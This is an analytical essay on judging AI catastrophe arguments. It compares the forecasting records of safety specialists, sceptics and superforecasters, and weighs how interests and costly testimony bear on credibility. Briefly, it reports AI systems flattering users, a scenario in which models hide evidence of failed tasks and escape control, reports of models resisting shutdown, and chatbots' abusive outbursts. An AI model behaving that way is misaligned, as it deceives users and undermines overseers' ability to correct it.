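AI safety specialists know the arguments for catastrophe best, and many have answered objections at length. But they lack independence and outside approval, because their teachers, employers, funders and reviewers often belong to the same community. An outsider should take their arguments seriously, especially where other researchers have repeated their experiments, but shouldn't count each additional specialist who agrees as separate evidence.

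Sceptical machine learning researchers belong to a field that has clearly proved itself by building systems that work, and they tend to have fewer ties to one another than safety specialists do. But many haven't shown that they know the arguments they reject. Most respondents to Severin Field's survey, for example, barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Their credentials show that they can build AI, but judging whether it could end in disaster takes other knowledge too. Their scepticism may also be less independent than it looks. If thousands of them are calm because they have all watched models make silly mistakes, their number adds little, since they are all relying on the same surface impression. They also can't speak for their whole profession, since many of their colleagues are worried.

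Unlike the other two groups, superforecasters were selected by a process that an outsider can understand. They earned the title by making accurate predictions, whatever they believed about AI. A few have also studied the arguments closely, including the nine who took part in the 2023 collaboration with worried specialists. But most don't have deep technical knowledge of AI, and their record covers questions that resolved within a few years. They also share a method, with many starting from how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and badly for anything truly new. If it fails for AI, it will fail for nearly all of them at once.

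## Do track records and interests show whom to believe?

An outsider who can't follow the technical arguments about AI can still check whether someone's earlier forecasts came true and who pays their salary. Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, these two need the least expertise to use. Enough forecasts about AI now have known outcomes to compare specialists with superforecasters, and the superforecasters have usually been worse at predicting how fast AI would improve. It is much less clear that the specialists' better record means they are right about the danger.

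### The tournament's first results

Superforecasters and specialists argued for four months in the 2022 persuasion tournament, which included 172 questions. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

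| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

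The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same kind of system improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The experts were also surprised, since they thought an Olympiad gold that early was less than 10% likely.

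Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters made up for their worse forecasts on AI with better ones on other subjects. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

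Superforecasters tend to expect slow change, which was a mistake about AI but a good guess about climate technology. Many of the other questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so expecting little change worked well there too. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. The overall tie is weak evidence about AI specialists, because the institute scored experts on their own subjects, and the people who were too hopeful about hydrogen were not the ones forecasting AI.

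The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. The best forecasters were about as worried as the worst, so the institute could not use short-run accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-run estimates to trust.

That doesn't prove accuracy is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. A score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation. It also mixes skills, since someone can be good at forecasting the price of hydrogen and know nothing about AI. Accuracy on AI questions alone would be a fairer test, but a handful of related outcomes is too few to rank individuals. The next large set of questions is due to be answered in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

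### Forecasts made since

Superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, in contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts did too, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

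In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at 69 forecasting questions and found that people had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other kinds of AI progress.

The best test of worried forecasters is a survey that asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most were early in their careers and had found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed their answers with the survey's organisers.

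| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
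| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters came close on most of the benchmarks. AI beat the median forecast on four of the five, but only narrowly on two of those. They were worse at predicting AI's effects on the world, guessing only about half the companies' actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, but the analysis doesn't show whether the most worried of the 421 did better than the least worried.

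The gap widened in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what those leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. His own forecast of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 was higher than most, but the best score passed 32% a year early and reached 94% by September.

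Machine learning researchers have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by decades. Those surveyed in December 2024 typically did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to such a problem in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

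Superforecasters have since changed their expectations. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Both groups still seem to have been too cautious about the near future. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, a new result showed an Anthropic model already managing tasks of just over three hours.

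The best-known forecast by worried specialists erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and escape human control. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised that estimate to about 75%. Even so, the scenario was closer than most forecasts. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied its models before publication and concluded that everything would take longer. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

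### Capability, misbehaviour and catastrophe

Nearly all of these results concern what AI systems can do. A case for danger also needs claims about how the systems will behave and whether their behaviour will end in catastrophe, and those claims have hardly been tested.

Some forecasts about capability bear directly on danger. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help in making such a weapon. They were wrong, but a model's ability to help with an attack doesn't mean that an attack will happen, and the rating was OpenAI's own judgement.

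Far fewer forecasts cover misbehaviour. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 leading models would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in a few rigged demonstrations, would hide evidence that they had failed a task. It also predicted that models in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which the AI Futures Project names as a possible counterexample to the last prediction. Users had partly provoked it, so it isn't clear whether the incident counts, but if it does, the worried forecasters were too optimistic on this point.

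This is an easy test, because chatbots were already flattering people when the scenario came out. Predictions about misbehaviour are also harder to score than predictions about exam results, because two people can agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether anybody predicted it. Reports that models resisted shutdown seemed to confirm a central prediction of the worried side, until ambiguous instructions turned out to explain much of the behaviour.

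A good record of predicting AI capability supports only the part of the argument that depends on capability. The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried specialists shows how small that part can be. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. If the sceptics became certain of this and changed no other belief, their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Almost all of the disagreement between the two groups was about what would happen after AI became that capable, which no benchmark can settle.

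Fast progress matters more if it leaves less time to prepare. The experts on the institute's panel thought a catastrophe was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Anyone who reasons as they do should worry more after the results of 2025 and 2026, even without a new argument about how a superhuman machine would behave.

### Why quiet years prove so little

Forecasts of catastrophe are especially hard to score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and good substitutes for the long-run outcome are difficult to find.

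Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 25% chance between now and 2100, spread evenly over the years, and another gives it 0.1%. The first would put the chance of getting through the next ten years safely at about 96%, and the second at nearly 100%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the second person's estimate by only about 1.04 to 1. Even reaching 2100 safely would favour it by just 1.33 to 1, because the first person also thought safety was the more likely outcome.

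The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is almost no evidence for the sceptics. It's no evidence for the specialists either, however many benchmark results they predicted correctly. It would be stronger evidence for the sceptics if AI systems had already become as powerful as the specialists fear and had been left in charge of important things.

High estimates with near dates are easier to test, but few specialists are willing to be so specific. Marcus Williams gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years, assuming no regulation and no agreed slowdown. If neither happens and humanity survives those three years, the evidence will favour someone who thought extinction very unlikely over Williams by more than three to one.

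### Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made bold forecasts about technology for longer than almost anyone else in AI safety. Ben Garfinkel's essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues against giving Yudkowsky's estimates special weight and collects some of his worst forecasts. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology able to destroy humanity would probably arrive by 2010, but it did not. In 2001 he thought his small team might build an AI that would surpass humans, most likely around 2008 or 2010, but they never did.

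In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described how a few programmers in a basement might find a key insight and write an AI that rewrote its own code and soon surpassed everyone. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Progress since then has needed enormous amounts of both, so Garfinkel thinks it fits Hanson's side better. He concludes that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions and be too confident in them.

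Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. After a long discussion in the comments, Garfinkel conceded that the essay hadn't properly supported its main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and that one example, about a mathematical argument for AI risk, perhaps didn't belong there. Garfinkel still thought the nanotechnology forecast was telling, and more than a silly student essay, because Yudkowsky had founded an organisation because of it and it closely resembled his later belief that AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

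The strongest reply in the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* came from another AI safety researcher, who thought that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, and that people who look more reliable may never have made a large claim. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but valued him for showing which ideas to take seriously, and pointed out that much of the effective altruism movement had since moved towards his views. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from giving good probabilities, and that by 2022 it mattered a great deal whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

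Garfinkel seems right about the probabilities. The movement's drift towards Yudkowsky is weak evidence for his views, because people who deferred to him would have drifted the same way if he were wrong. But his failed forecasts are also weaker evidence about danger than they seem. Nanotechnology and home-made superintelligence didn't arrive when he predicted, so he was wrong about capability. The claim that they would kill us if they came remains untested.

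Yudkowsky has since done better on at least one question. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) credits him with winning a bet against Paul Christiano that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a chance of at least 16%, and Christiano about 8%. Both thought it unlikely, and both worry about AI, so the bet can't show whether worried people forecast better than calm ones.

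The ledger, a small site that has AI models check its verdicts, had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August 2026 and counted four of those as misses. One was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That refutes his advice, but it doesn't show whether the software can read a scan better than a doctor. The other misses were claims by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, about what AI would do by the end of 2025. The ledger marks a forecast wrong if it comes true late, whereas Todd treats a year's delay as a small error, so the company leaders look unreliable in the ledger but nearly the best in Todd's account.

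Sceptics have fewer graded forecasts. The ledger lists as pending Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about ten years away or more. Marcus's remark about Schmidt looks bad, but judging him by one remark that a critic picked out is no fairer than judging Yudkowsky by Garfinkel's list. People also tend not to notice a claim that something won't happen soon while it is true. Many sceptics were right that AI would not transform employment or economic output by 2026, and Todd notes that most other forecasters were too. The largest claims on the worried side are also unsettled. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, lists superintelligence and an explosion of AI progress as pending.

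### Who gains from which answer?

If records can't show who is right about catastrophe, perhaps interests can at least show whom to discount. Everyone in the debate has some.

AI safety specialists' salaries, grants and reputations depend on the risk being serious. A researcher who decided that it was tiny would undermine the case for her own job and might disappoint her friends. But someone who only wanted to be rich would seldom choose safety research at a university. Transformer reports that a typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Status is probably a stronger incentive than money, and it may favour the conclusion that the danger is grave but solvable, because a trivial or hopeless danger would not justify a research grant.

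AI companies need customers and regulators to believe that their products are manageable, but investors are more excited by a product that might transform the world. Transformer calls the result of these competing interests "safety-washing". Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies warn that theirs could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. Such a warning can make a company look both powerful and trustworthy.

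The warnings began before OpenAI had chatbots to sell, so they aren't merely advertising. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI was founded that December and had no product to sell for years afterwards, though such warnings may have helped it to attract staff and donors.

Sceptics have interests too. Machine learning researchers don't want to believe that their life's work is dangerous, as Yoshua Bengio admitted about himself. LeCun dismissed talk of extinction while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and later left to start a company that is developing an alternative to today's language models. Both jobs suit someone who thinks those models are limited and not very dangerous. But interests and opinions often match without either having corrupted the other. LeCun may have chosen the jobs because of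 his opinions, just as a worried student chooses a job in AI safety.

An interest is a reason to ignore a person's statement only if they would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a company's new model is unsafe. The company's spokesman would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 95% of the time if it weren't. When he says it's safe, our estimate of that chance falls only to 9.6%. We should largely ignore him, but we shouldn't believe the opposite of what he says.

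### Giving something up to speak

Now suppose one of the company's engineers publicly calls the model unsafe. She risks her job by doing so, so perhaps she would do it 20% of the time if the model were unsafe and 4% if it were safe. Her warning would raise our estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to about 36%. Testimony against interest is valuable when the speaker would have been much less likely to give it if it were false.

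Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known example in AI. He left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised AI companies for a lack of transparency. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *AI Futures Project*, he gave up equity rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned, so he may not have lost the money. But he expected to lose it when he refused to sign, and his refusal is hard to explain unless he meant what he said.

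The sacrifice he made by refusing to sign is good evidence about OpenAI and his own sincerity, but it adds little to the case for catastrophe. He had worked inside OpenAI, so his complaint that companies weren't open about what they were doing came from experience that outsiders lacked. He was in a much weaker position to know whether a future superintelligence would escape control. He had worried about that before he joined, and would probably have refused to sign whether or not the worry was justified. People have also given up fortunes for religions that contradict one another, so a willingness to sacrifice is weak evidence that a belief is true.

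Hinton's departure from Google is similar. He was 75 and had good reason to retire anyway, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. His change of mind is more informative than his resignation, because for most of his career he had every reason to think neural networks were good for the world, and he now says they may be a threat to it.

Someone who leaves an AI company in protest may lose money but gain respect, an audience and a job in AI safety. Kokotajlo's departure made him famous, and he went on to found the organisation behind *AI 2027*. After leaving, he therefore had an interest in staying worried about AI, though that doesn't make him insincere.

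A safety specialist would be testifying against her own interest if she announced that the risk is small. She might lose her grant and some of her friends, and newspapers probably wouldn't report it. Smaller admissions are easier to find. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that AI was progressing more slowly than in the scenario that made them well known. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had doubted that scenario, made the opposite admission. Neel Nanda weakened a warning from his own side by offering a reassuring explanation of the shutdown results. He also published the experiments, so a reader who distrusts his motives can ask someone else to repeat them.
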